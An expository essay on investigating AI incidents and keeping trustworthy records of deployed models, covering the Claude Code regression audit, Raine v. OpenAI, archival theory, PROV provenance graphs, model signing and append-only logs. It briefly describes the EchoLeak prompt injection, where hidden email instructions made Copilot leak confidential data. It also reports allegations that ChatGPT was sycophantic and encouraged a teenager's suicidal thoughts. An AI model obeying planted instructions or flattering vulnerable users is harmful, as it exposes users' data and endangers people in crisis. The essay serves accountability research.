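The most thorough outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD, who had kept her team's logs. Her audit on GitHub covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 reasoning blocks and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing first, and that it reasoned less deeply than before.

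The tool-call records were much better evidence than a run of bad answers. Each call has a date and a type, so Laurenzo could count how often the model read files per edit and see when the ratio changed. Anthropic's own tests had not initially reproduced the problems users described.

The audit still could not identify the cause. According to vibecodehq, a website about AI coding, the logs run from January to early April, so they end before the brevity instruction began. InfoQ's remark that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes can therefore apply to only two of them. Vibecodehq also suggests that the team's work went well until early February and then deteriorated. If so, the decline began before the first of Anthropic's changes. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, and a change of model or a change in the team's tasks might explain part of the difference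 between the early and late logs.

Laurenzo had Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, analyse the logs. Other people can check its counts of reads and edits against the files, so that part of the analysis doesn't depend on trusting the model. Its judgements about the quality of its own reasoning are weaker evidence.

InfoQ also reports a problem that Anthropic's report does not address: users say Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expect. Only the detailed logs show these handoffs. Because a single session can involve several models, a log needs to identify the model for each call.

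### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. It also promised to apply instructions written for a specific model only to that model. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. For any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, it will add a waiting period, more tests and a gradual rollout.

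Anthropic also ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the caching fault. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not, so Anthropic is giving the reviewer access to more of the company's code.

These measures should catch more faults before they reach users, and the audit tools should help Anthropic's own investigators. But gradual rollouts will make some investigations harder, because investigators will need a record of who received each change as well as a table of dates like the one above. Anthropic also set up an X account and GitHub threads to explain product decisions, but it did not promise to tell users about every prompt change. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for such notices because Anthropic's published benchmark scores came from an older prompt.

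The report was also written after the event by the company whose product failed. Another commenter suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money and that its stated reason, speed, was an excuse. Anthropic does say it wanted to reduce the cost of resuming a session, though it describes this as the user's cost. A note of the reason, written when an engineer proposed the change, would be better evidence than Anthropic's later explanation or the commenter's suspicion.

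### Running it again

If someone has kept the old software, investigators can do more than match dates. They can run the same task on the old and new configurations, changing one part at a time to see which change brings the fault back.

In a post on Google's developer forum, *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a user reported that the model's longer answers were cut off after an update to a coding program. The problem went away when the user reinstalled the previous version, returned when they updated again, and disappeared after a second downgrade. The model and prompts were the same each time. This is only one person's report, but the repeated switching makes coincidence unlikely and suggests that the cause was the program rather than the model. The user could run this test only because the old version was still available.

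Investigators need the provider's help to run the same experiment on the weights or the hidden system prompt. Ezell and colleagues say that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and runtime environment, and that serious cases may justify giving investigators access to the model's internals. They suggest providing this access on the provider's premises or through a restricted interface.

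An attempt to rerun an incident exactly may fail. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the temperature and the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate random choices. Even with the same seed, rounding differences on busy servers can change a word in the output. In a long agent task, one different word early on can lead the model to open a different file and take a different path from there. The outside world may have changed too. A web page may have new text, or a shopping cart that was full during the incident may be empty.

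An investigator with a complete log can avoid some of this by supplying everything up to the moment before the error and generating only the next step, many times over, to measure how often the fault occurs. If a fault occurs 2% of the time, the investigator needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so ten clean reruns would be almost no evidence that the original report was wrong.

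Anthropic's engineers could have repeated a user's prompts hundreds of times in an internal build without seeing the caching bug, because their environment suppressed it. A rerun that doesn't show a fault is weak evidence unless its configuration closely matches the one in which the fault was reported.

### What incident reports contain

Ezell and colleagues propose what to record about incidents involving AI agents. They group causes into system factors (such as training or the system prompt), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking an instruction). "Cognitive errors" refers to visible mistakes and doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like mind. Under their proposal, every incident report would give the exact model and system version, any settings that aren't sensitive, and the tools involved with their versions. Developers would keep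 more detailed records for investigators, including complete inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning and a change log for each version. The written reasoning may mislead investigators, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed to stop the email and the leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Those explanations might call for different repairs, and an outsider would need the logs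 and the record of the patch to judge whether Microsoft had made the right one.

Public incident databases do not systematically record this kind of information. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their cases from news articles, and Ezell and colleagues found that their data lacked activity logs, system details and information about tools. A model's version would normally appear only if a journalist had reported it. The AI Incident Database classifies cases by sector, type of harm and likely technical cause. For example, it attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", but nobody could tell from public information whether other factors, such as the instructions given to human raters, had contributed.

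This limits what researchers can learn from many incidents together. Ten reports about "ChatGPT" in one month could describe one faulty update or ten unrelated problems, and researchers can't tell which without knowing the versions involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. It mentions fault-tree analysis, in which an investigator starts from the harm and works back through the combinations of conditions that could have produced it. A 2024 study by Mylius used language models to suggest such causes from incident reports. For a forgetful Claude Code session, the tree would combine a program version that had the caching fault with an hour of inactivity, and a news report would be unlikely to mention either condition.

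A user who knows none of this can still help by including the conversation's identifier when reporting a problem to OpenAI. The company can use the identifier to find the logs, but outsiders still depend on the company to look.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts as a result of deliberate design choices. No court has ruled on whether these claims are true.

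Part of the case depends on what OpenAI's behaviour policy was on particular dates. The parents allege that ChatGPT originally had to refuse questions about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations" instead. According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

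If the dates and figures are right, they establish the order of events but not the cause. A company can publish a policy before or after it trains a model to follow it, so a court would need to know when OpenAI changed the model Adam used. OpenAI might have made other changes in the same weeks, and a teenager in a worsening crisis might have written more anyway. If OpenAI still has the model's configurations from before and after February, running Adam's conversations through both would give more direct evidence of what the change did.

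The complaint names GPT-4o as the defective product and alleges that it was designed to be sycophantic, but that name covered several versions while Adam was using ChatGPT, from September 2024 to April 2025. OpenAI has admitted that one GPT-4o update was too sycophantic, but it began releasing that update on 24 April, 13 days after Adam's death. His parents would therefore need other evidence of how the versions he used behaved.

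Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked for their cases to be handled together with the Raines', arguing that all eight involved "the same version of that product" and harms in or after April 2025. It is doubtful that both claims are true, because OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o in the last week of that month. One of the eight cases, Zane Shamblin's, also depends on a change of model. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises his parents' allegation that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

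The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, granted the request to coordinate the Raines' case with 11 others. OpenAI had supported the request and Matthew Raine had opposed it. The judge found the cases complex and suitable for coordination, but made no finding about which version anyone had used.

OpenAI disputes the parents' account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said the original complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Full transcripts would show what Adam and ChatGPT wrote, but the court would also need a record of the configuration that produced a reply to connect that reply to a policy or an update.

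In July 2026, a judge began planning how the coordinated cases would proceed. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen lawsuits, that lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

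## What does archival theory require of a trustworthy record?

The judges and juries in the California cases may have to decide how far to trust transcripts and logs that OpenAI's own software produced. Archivists have long faced the same problem with paper, and they distinguish several kinds of trust that people easily confuse.

*Trusted Data Forever* (Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues, 2022) defines a record as a document with stable content and fixed form that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps for further action or reference. A log that software writes while a model answers is a record of that answer. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Code is a record of the company's investigation, but not of the changes its engineers had made weeks earlier.

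### Keeping documents with their origins

During the French Revolution, officials moved the papers of law courts, abbeys, royal ministries and exiled princes into a single depository in Paris. Its first two directors sorted everything into five divisions, including "judicial" and "historical", and in many cases later readers could not tell where a document had come from. Duchein (1983), in *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems of Respect des fonds in Archival Science*, traces the remedy to a circular of 24 April 1841, in which the French government told archivists to keep all documents from the same body, family or person together. Archivists call such a group a fonds, and they call the rule respect des fonds.

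Duchein gives the example of a map in the papers of an exploring expedition. Its presence there is evidence about the expedition, and the map loses much of its interest if someone moves it to a map collection. The same thing happens when a researcher copies 500 harmful answers from several companies' chatbots into a spreadsheet and sorts them by topic. The spreadsheet keeps the text of each answer but doesn't show which product gave it or what the user had written before it.

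Archivists also try to preserve original order, the arrangement the creator gave the documents. In a ministry's file, an engineer's warning may sit just before the minister's approval of a bridge, which suggests the minister had seen the warning. Filing the two documents under their authors' names would hide this. Similarly, sorting the tool calls in an AI agent's log by type would show how many files the model read and edited, but not whether it read a file before editing it.

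### Custody and selection

In his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), the English archivist Hilary Jenkinson argued that archives are good evidence only if they have stayed in the unbroken custody of responsible keepers. A treaty that has never left the foreign ministry is easier to trust than one that turns up at a dealer's shop, because someone could have altered or replaced the second during the years nobody can account for. Likewise, a transcript that goes straight from a provider's server to a court is easier to trust than a screenshot that strangers have reposted on a forum.

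Jenkinson thought the office that made the records should decide what to destroy, because archivists would introduce their own bias. Theodore Schellenberg, who worked at the US National Archives and faced far more paper than it could hold, disagreed. In *Modern Archives* (1956), he gave archivists a central role in appraisal, the decision about what to keep. He distinguished a record's primary value, its use to the office that made it, from its secondary value to everyone else. Completed census forms lose most of their primary value once officials have published the totals, but family historians may need them a century later.

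AI companies have a similar problem of volume. If Cursor replaced its Composer model every five hours, it would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year. A replaced checkpoint may have little value to Cursor, but a customer investigating a damaged codebase may need that exact one. A sensible appraisal rule might be to keep every checkpoint for a few months, while complaints are still arriving, and then only one a week plus any that were in use during a serious incident. Jenkinson's rule would leave this choice to Cursor alone, even though Cursor has an interest in how the complaints turn out. An outsider would choose under Schellenberg's rule, and would need to understand the product well enough to do so.

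### Reliable, accurate and authentic

Good custody can't correct a record that was wrong from the start. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, studied this problem through diplomatics, the study of the form of documents, which grew out of efforts to tell genuine medieval charters from forgeries. In *Reliability and Authenticity*, she calls a record reliable when people can treat it as standing for the fact it is about, which depends only on how complete its form is and how well its makers controlled the procedure for creating it. A record is authentic when it is what it appears to be and nobody has manipulated or replaced it since it was created. Frontoni and colleagues divide authenticity into identity and integrity, both of which must be intact.

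Duranti compares two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs the first and sends it through the records office, but emails the second directly, without copying the records office or asking for confirmation. Both are originals, but the first is more reliable because it went through a better-controlled procedure. Locking the email in a safe afterwards would protect its authenticity but would not make it more reliable.

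Accuracy ordinarily means that the data are correct. Frontoni and colleagues define it as data being unchanged and unchangeable, but that definition is hard to tell apart from integrity. The ordinary meaning is therefore more useful here.

The distinctions matter for a chat log that contains the name of one model when another answered, as may have happened to ChatGPT subscribers in the summer of 2026. Here are four ways in which a model's name might end up in a log:

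| How the name got into the log | Accurate? | Reliable? | Authentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The serving software wrote the name of the model that ran | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The software copied the user's menu choice, but another model answered | No | No | Yes |
| The software copied the user's menu choice, and that model did answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| The serving software wrote the right name, and someone later changed it | No | Only before the change | No |

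Nobody has tampered with the log in the second row, so an expert could truthfully testify that it is authentic, but it is still unreliable evidence of which model answered. The log in the third row is also unreliable because the model name in it is correct only by luck.

Suppose that a router diverts 3% of turns to a weaker model. A log that records the model the user picked from the menu will be right for 97% of turns, but it will be less accurate for the conversations an investigator is likely to read, because people complain more about bad answers. If users complain about 1% of ordinary replies and 20% of diverted ones, the log will be wrong for 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0097), or about 38%, of the replies they complain about.

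Reliability also depends on which fact the record is used to establish. The same log may be good evidence of what the user typed and when. It would also be good evidence of the user's menu choice if its designers had labelled the field "model selected" instead of "model".

Duranti warned in the 1990s that adding a time stamp or an electronic seal, as companies often do when digital records are doubted, does not make a badly made record reliable. If a log gives the wrong model name, sealing it preserves the error and may make people more inclined to believe it. A 2008 framework by Duranti, Suderman and Todd, quoted by InterPARES Trust, makes a record's creator solely responsible for its reliability. An outside archive can therefore protect a provider's logs but can't make unreliable ones reliable.

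The 2016 edition of ISO 15489, the international standard for managing records, lists similar qualities that a record should have: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. To be reliable, a record should give a full and accurate account of an event, and someone with direct knowledge, or a system in routine use, should create it at the time or soon afterwards. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, and it is usable if people can find, open and interpret it within a reasonable time. A log that identifies a model only as "gpt-5-a-t-mini" might have the first three qualities but not be usable, because an outsider would need a list of what the provider's internal names mean.

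### Planning a record before it exists

The Australian archival theorist Frank Upward developed the records continuum in the 1990s as an alternative to the life-cycle model, in which a record moves from active use in an office to storage in an archive. In *Archives and AI*, Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues (2021) describe the continuum's four dimensions as create, capture, organise and pluralise, and stress that these affect one another and don't simply follow in order.

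An architect creates a document by drawing a plan for a house. A city clerk captures it by filing it with the dated application, and the city organises it with its other building files so that staff can find it. The plan is pluralised when people outside the city government use it, such as a neighbour in a boundary dispute or a historian. With a chatbot, the model creates an answer, and software captures it with the time and the configuration. The provider organises it by linking it to complaints and to the version history, and a regulator may later pluralise it by comparing it with records from other companies.

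The later uses of a record should shape what is captured when it is created. If a regulator will need to know which model gave an answer, the software must record that at the time of the answer. Nobody can reliably add it a year later, just as a clerk who didn't stamp the date on a plan can't recover the date from the drawing.

### Are the weights a record?

A model's weights may count as a record in archival theory, even though nobody can read them as a document and the most obvious reason to keep them is to run them. Archivists also keep musical scores, which are instructions for future performances as well as evidence of a composer's work. Duranti and Thibodeau (2006), in *The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments*, call these prospective records and contrast them with retrospective ones, such as a recording of a concert. They divide prospective records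 into instructive ones, which people read, and enabling ones, which a computer runs. They don't treat all software as a record, but they include software that someone creates and uses to carry out one specific activity.

On this view, a fixed set of weights can be an enabling record of the service it supports, if the provider keeps the weights and links them to its other records. The weights are also the subject of other records, and the two roles don't conflict. The weights can help an investigator reproduce a behaviour, but they won't show who approved their release, which users received them or when. A file of weights on an unlabelled disk is therefore a poor record, even if every number is intact.

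Duranti and Thibodeau add that an active enabling record must stay in its original system, or in one that works identically, to do what it was made to do. A provider that saved the weights but not the rest of the configuration would not meet this requirement.

### Can something that keeps changing be a record?

The main objection to using archival theory here is that it assumes documents are fixed, while a deployed model keeps changing. Archivists' own research partly supports this objection. InterPARES, an international project on preserving authentic electronic records, began in 1999 by requiring every record to have a fixed form and unchangeable content. Its researchers examined 22 electronic systems and found that only 12 contained records.

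A later phase studied VanMap, a digital map used by Vancouver's city departments. Each update overwrote the old data, and staff sometimes also changed the map's layers. After an update, nobody could reproduce the map that an official had consulted when making a decision. A model alias has much the same problem if the provider keeps no history, because the name stays in use after the model it referred to is gone.

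Duranti and Thibodeau answered the objection by relaxing the requirement of fixity. They argue that a document may vary and still be a record if fixed rules limit the variation, a property they call bounded variability. For example, an online sales catalogue shows different pages to different customers, but all its content is stored, and the same choices always produce the same display. The record is the whole stored catalogue, including the rules for displaying it. But if the rules themselves change, Duranti and Thibodeau find it difficult to see how the document could be a record, except perhaps as a draft.

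A pinned model with a fixed prompt and fixed software is partly like the catalogue, because its rules stay the same, but its answers are not stored in advance for someone to select. The set of possible answers is finite, but its bounds are too wide to be informative. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

To save effort, medieval notaries often wrote down only the details of a transaction, such as the names, the date and the property, on a sheet called an imbreviatura. A separate book contained the standard wording for each type of deed. By combining the two, a notary could produce a complete deed on request, even centuries later. This worked because the same details and wording always gave the same deed. A model may give a different answer to the same prompt each time, so an AI provider that stores each user's prompt and one copy of the configuration must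 also save the answer.

The InterPARES reply therefore covers a fixed configuration as an enabling record and a saved transcript as a retrospective one. It doesn't cover "ChatGPT" or chat-latest over time, because their rules change. For VanMap, Duranti and Thibodeau recommended saving a history file before every update, the instructions for producing each display, and a description of how each department used the map. The equivalent for a model is a series of fixed configurations and a log that connects them.

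InterPARES had earlier made a similar suggestion, to keep the latest version of a changing object with a complete log of its changes. Duranti and Thibodeau accepted this in principle, provided the creator actually used the two together as its record, but thought it highly impractical. That objection is no longer strong for prompts and code, because programmers now routinely use software that stores every revision. Weights take up far more space, but a provider can store each version it deploys.

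Saving a copy before each update still fails when nobody knows about the update. When OpenAI accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time, nobody would have thought to save the old setting first. Software should therefore also save the live configuration at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has approved a change.

### More than one creator

Respect des fonds works best when one body created all the documents, as an abbey or a small firm might. Cook, in *The Concept of the Archival Fonds in the Post-Custodial Era*, argues that this is rarely the case in large modern organisations. One department may start a series of files that another takes over, and several offices may contribute to the same database at once. He describes a missionary priest who keeps a journal in one book while serving in several parishes. The journal's contents belong to the official records of each parish as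 well as to his own papers.

Many AI models have a similarly divided origin. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, a second company fine-tunes it on medical advice, and a hospital adds a system prompt and a search tool. A patient then receives a dangerous dose. The error might come from the original training, the medical examples or a page the search tool found. The developer has records of the training, the second company has records of the examples, and the hospital has records of the search. An investigator relying on a form with one space for "model creator" would learn of only one of the three.

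The three companies also change their parts at different times. If the developer withdraws a faulty version in May, then in August the fine-tuner may still be selling a product built on it, and the hospital may know only the product's name.

Cook solves this by treating the fonds as a description of how records relate to their creators, rather than as a set of documents kept in one place. If an author leaves papers to three universities, they are still one fonds. Similarly, the three companies can each keep their own records of the hospital's model, as long as each uses identifiers that the others recognise. The hospital's log should give the fine-tuner's exact version, and the fine-tuner's records should give the exact weights it started from.

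Later writers have broadened the idea of provenance. Writing in *Archival Science*, Bak (2024) treats it as the entire history of a record, including the people who designed the technology behind it. *The power of provenance in the records continuum* extends the idea of co-creators to people archivists once regarded only as the subjects of records. On this view, the patient who typed the question helped create the transcript and should have some rights over it.

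No log could include everyone who counts as a creator in this broad sense. Bak accepts that any description of provenance will be partial, and that archivists have to choose what to include based on their resources and who will use the records. Archivists also haven't settled on a definition of provenance. *Archival Science* published 18 essays on the concept in 2024. According to the announcement, *Special Issue on Provenance in Archival Science* (2024), the editors wrote in their introduction that it was premature to assess provenance while its meanings were "so volatile". For an incident investigation, a reasonable minimum is to identify every organisation that could have changed the answer.

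### Recording how and why

A list of versions and creators leaves out how people made their decisions. Archivists call this kind of information paradata, a word borrowed from the sociologist Mick Couper, who introduced it in the late 1990s for by-products of computerised surveys, such as keystrokes, which can show that respondents struggled with a question. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) adopts the InterPARES definition, which covers the procedures and tools used to create and process an information resource and the people who carried out those procedures.

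If an archivist uses an AI model to decide which of a million emails in a collection are too sensitive to publish, the emails' dates and senders are metadata, meaning information about another information resource. The paradata would include which model the archivist used, its settings, and who checked its decisions. The same idea applies to a model's own history. Its version number and release date are metadata. Its paradata would include a note that testers disliked the model's tone and that managers released it anyway because the test scores were good.

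Not everyone thinks the term "paradata" is necessary. Mark Mudge, who works on digital images of historical objects, called the boundary between paradata and metadata a "distinction without a difference", though he agreed that creators should document their process. Cameron and colleagues themselves report that definitions vary between fields. Whatever it is called, information about process is easy to lose. Release dates are often public, so people can look them up later, but the reasons for a decision may exist only in meetings and in the memories of staff who then leave.

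### What archivists told AI researchers

In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued that institutions like archives could help AI researchers deal with consent, power and representation in their training data. AI developers often gather as much data as they can from the web, while archives have policies and trained staff to decide what to collect and how to describe it.

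Archival scholars welcomed the attention but replied that the lessons should also include provenance, which is central to their work. They had three main concerns. No collection is a neutral sample of the past, because people with power decide what to record and keep. Data also has contributors other than its copyright holder, including the workers who label it and the people it describes. And a standard form can't settle questions of provenance without trained people to interpret the evidence.

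This debate is about training data, but the first and third points apply equally to records of deployed models. A provider's changelog contains only what its staff noticed and chose to publish, so someone who knows the product has to compare the changelog with the logs and test results.

### Requirements for AI records

Together, these ideas lead to requirements that a provider or deployer could check:

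| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The component that runs the model writes the model's identity into the log at the time | Divert some test requests and see whether the log gives the model that answered |
| The provider saves each configuration as a fixed, complete unit | Run an old version from storage |
| The provider saves answers as well as prompts | Retrieve a past answer without generating it again |
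| Each record links to the others from the same activity | Start from one complaint and find the configuration, the last change and its approval |
| The records identify every organisation that could have changed the answer | Trace a deployed model back to the original weights |
| Staff record their reasons when they make a decision | Compare the date of the note with the date of the change |
| Nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace | Change a test entry and see whether a reviewer can tell |
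| An outsider can find and interpret the records | Ask someone from another company to explain an entry |

The requirements can conflict with users' privacy, especially when the saved answers concern someone's health, so a provider may need to delete some transcripts early. It can still keep the configuration and the log of changes, which need not contain anything personal. A provider that can't meet all the requirements at once should start with the first, because it may never find out which model answered a question if its software didn't record that at the time. It can improve its storage, links and access rules later.

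## How can a model's history be recorded so that others can check it?

Computing already has tools for two of the archival requirements. The PROV standard is used to describe how records are linked, and hashes, signatures and append-only logs expose alterations. None of these tools stops a provider from recording false information, whether dishonestly or by mistake, so researchers are also developing ways to prove which model produced an answer.

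### A graph of what came from what

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), written for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, sets out a common vocabulary for provenance. The vocabulary has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a weights file, a prompt or an answer. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a training run. An agent is a person, organisation or running program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

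Relations connect these items into a graph:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Generation | An activity finishes producing an entity |
| Usage | An activity begins to use an entity |
| Derivation | One entity results from transforming or updating another |
| Revision | A derivation in which the new entity keeps much of the old one's content |
| Specialisation | One entity is a more specific version of another, such as the BBC's home page on 23 March and the BBC's home page in general |
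| Invalidation | An entity stops being available |

Suppose a company offers an alias called "helper" that points to snapshot A, which runs with system prompt P1. The company then makes three changes and logs one answer.

| Time | Event | What the graph records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | An engineer fine-tunes A on dataset D | The training run used A and D and generated B. B is a revision of A. |
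| 9 March, 09:00 | Maya edits the system prompt | The edit used P1 and generated P2. P2 is a revision of P1. Maya is the agent. |
| 9 March, 10:00 | A deployment program moves the alias from A to B | The move used B, invalidated helper-1 (the alias while it pointed to A) and generated helper-2 (the alias while it points to B). Both are specialisations of "helper". The program acted on behalf of the release team. |
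| 9 March, 10:05 | A server answers a customer's question, Q | The answering activity used B, P1 and Q and generated answer R. |

The server used P1 at 10:05 because it had not yet loaded Maya's new prompt. In PROV's notation, the last row becomes:

```
used(answer1, B)
used(answer1, P1)
used(answer1, Q)
wasGeneratedBy(R, answer1, 2026-03-09T10:05:00)
```

An investigator can now ask which answers came from B with the old prompt. A program looks for every activity a that used both, and returns what it generated:

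{r : used(a, B) and used(a, P1) and wasGeneratedBy(r, a), for some a}

The result includes R. Someone who looked only at the dates of the changes would have concluded that no such answer existed, because Maya replaced the prompt an hour before customers could reach B.

The same graph supports other searches. If dataset D turns out to contain harmful medical advice, an investigator can follow the links forward from D to B and then to every answer B produced. To find out what "helper" referred to at 09:30 on 9 March, the investigator finds the specialisation valid at that time, helper-1, and follows it to A. The developer who asked OpenAI when gpt-4o began pointing to its August 2024 snapshot needed a record like this.

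The graph records helper-2, not B, as the specialisation of the alias because B existed for a week before the alias pointed to it. It doesn't mark A as invalidated, since developers can still request A by its own name.

PROV can combine records from several organisations. Each can publish its statements as a bundle, a named set of descriptions with its own author and date. In the earlier example of a hospital using a fine-tuned model, the developer, the fine-tuner and the hospital could each publish a bundle, and an investigator could merge the bundles wherever they used the same identifiers. If two bundles conflicted, the investigator would know which organisation had made each statement.

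A PROV record can still be nearly useless, because many details are optional. A provider could follow the standard and record only that model B derives from model A, without the date, the training run or anyone's name. A companion standard contains rules that catch impossible histories, such as an activity using a file before the file existed, but they would not catch a plausible false statement.

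### Hashes and signatures

Anyone who controls a PROV graph can rewrite it. To reveal changes, engineers use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a company can publish the digest of its weights, without revealing the weights themselves, and can't later pass off other weights as the originals.

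An outsider could work out a short prompt by hashing likely wordings until one matched the recorded hash. A company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it. When needed, the company can give both the prompt and the number to an investigator.

A digest doesn't identify who published a file, so the company also adds a signature, which it computes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing a whole model. The signer makes a manifest, which lists the model's files with a digest for each, and signs it. The files can include the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If someone swaps the tokenizer, its digest no longer matches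 the manifest, and if they edit the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

Anyone who steals a private signing key can use it to sign any model. To reduce this risk, *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, recommends a certificate that is tied to the signer's identity and lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also puts the certificate and signature in a public log, where a company can look for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

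Other claims about a model can use the same tools. In-toto is a format for statements that pair a file's digest with a claim about the file. GitHub user ralphbean explains that model signatures, lists of components and SLSA provenance can all take this form. SLSA is a software security framework, and its provenance statements describe how someone built a file. Readers can match the statements by their shared digest. Ralphbean also asks whether the model's signature should cover the digests of the other statements. If it doesn't, someone could remove an unfavourable statement without invalidating the signature.

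Some companies sign the weights they distribute. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says that the company uses the OpenSSF format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog. In its example, the user starts with software labelled "latest", looks inside for the exact version of the weights, "bf16-tool-calling-fix", and downloads the signature for that version. The signature therefore belongs to a fixed version, even though the "latest" label can be moved to a different one. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental.

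A signature on the original weights gives little assurance about a quantised copy that someone else made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, to find out whether an outsider could rebuild each quantised file from its source and get exactly the same bytes. None of the repositories recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, partly because GGUF has no field for it. As a result, none met their standard for reproducibility.

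Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files they targeted. They reproduced seven of eight exactly after supplying two missing pieces of information, a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. A few more lines of documentation would therefore have made most of these files checkable. By comparison, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, pass continuous tests of whether they can be rebuilt exactly.

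### Logs that only grow

A company can sign a false version of its own history. For example, it can replace an entry about a faulty prompt with a milder one and sign the new entry. An append-only log makes the replacement detectable.

The design comes from web security. Companies called certification authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. A mistaken or malicious certificate can let an impostor pose as a bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs in which a bank can look for certificates it never requested.

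Each log uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For an entry d and two neighbouring hashes, the rules are:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ d)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a parent as an entry. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

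A log's operator can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying a short list of hashes instead of all the other entries. In a log of eight entries, the proof for the third consists of three hashes, one each for the fourth entry, the first two entries together and the last four together. The checker hashes the third entry, combines the result with these hashes one at a time and compares the final hash with the root. Each added hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

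An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the current tree, but not that the older entries are unchanged. The operator could rewrite the entry about the faulty prompt, rebuild the tree and issue valid inclusion proofs for the new version. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that the new log begins with the entire old log.

Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries and returns when it has seven. The operator supplies one hash, which covers entries five to seven. The auditor combines it with the saved root and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator has changed any of the first four entries, the check fails. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

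The auditor must have saved the old root. An operator could also show different logs to different people. Laurie and colleagues warn of this and say their protocol doesn't solve it. Outsiders can detect it by comparing the roots they have received. If the operator signs each root, two conflicting roots for the same number of entries are evidence the operator can't easily deny.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to signed statements about any product. Microsoft describes one such service, which adds a signed statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. An AI provider could register each new configuration and attach the receipt's number to the answers that configuration produces.

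Public logs work better for configurations than for conversations. *VCT* (2026) points out that conversations contain private information, and that normal use can change earlier records as well as add new ones. A provider could publish only the root of a private log and give each user the proof for their own conversation.

Certificate Transparency also has a means of enforcement that AI lacks. Browsers can refuse a certificate that isn't in a log, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every one. A chatbot's user has no software that rejects an answer from an unlogged configuration.

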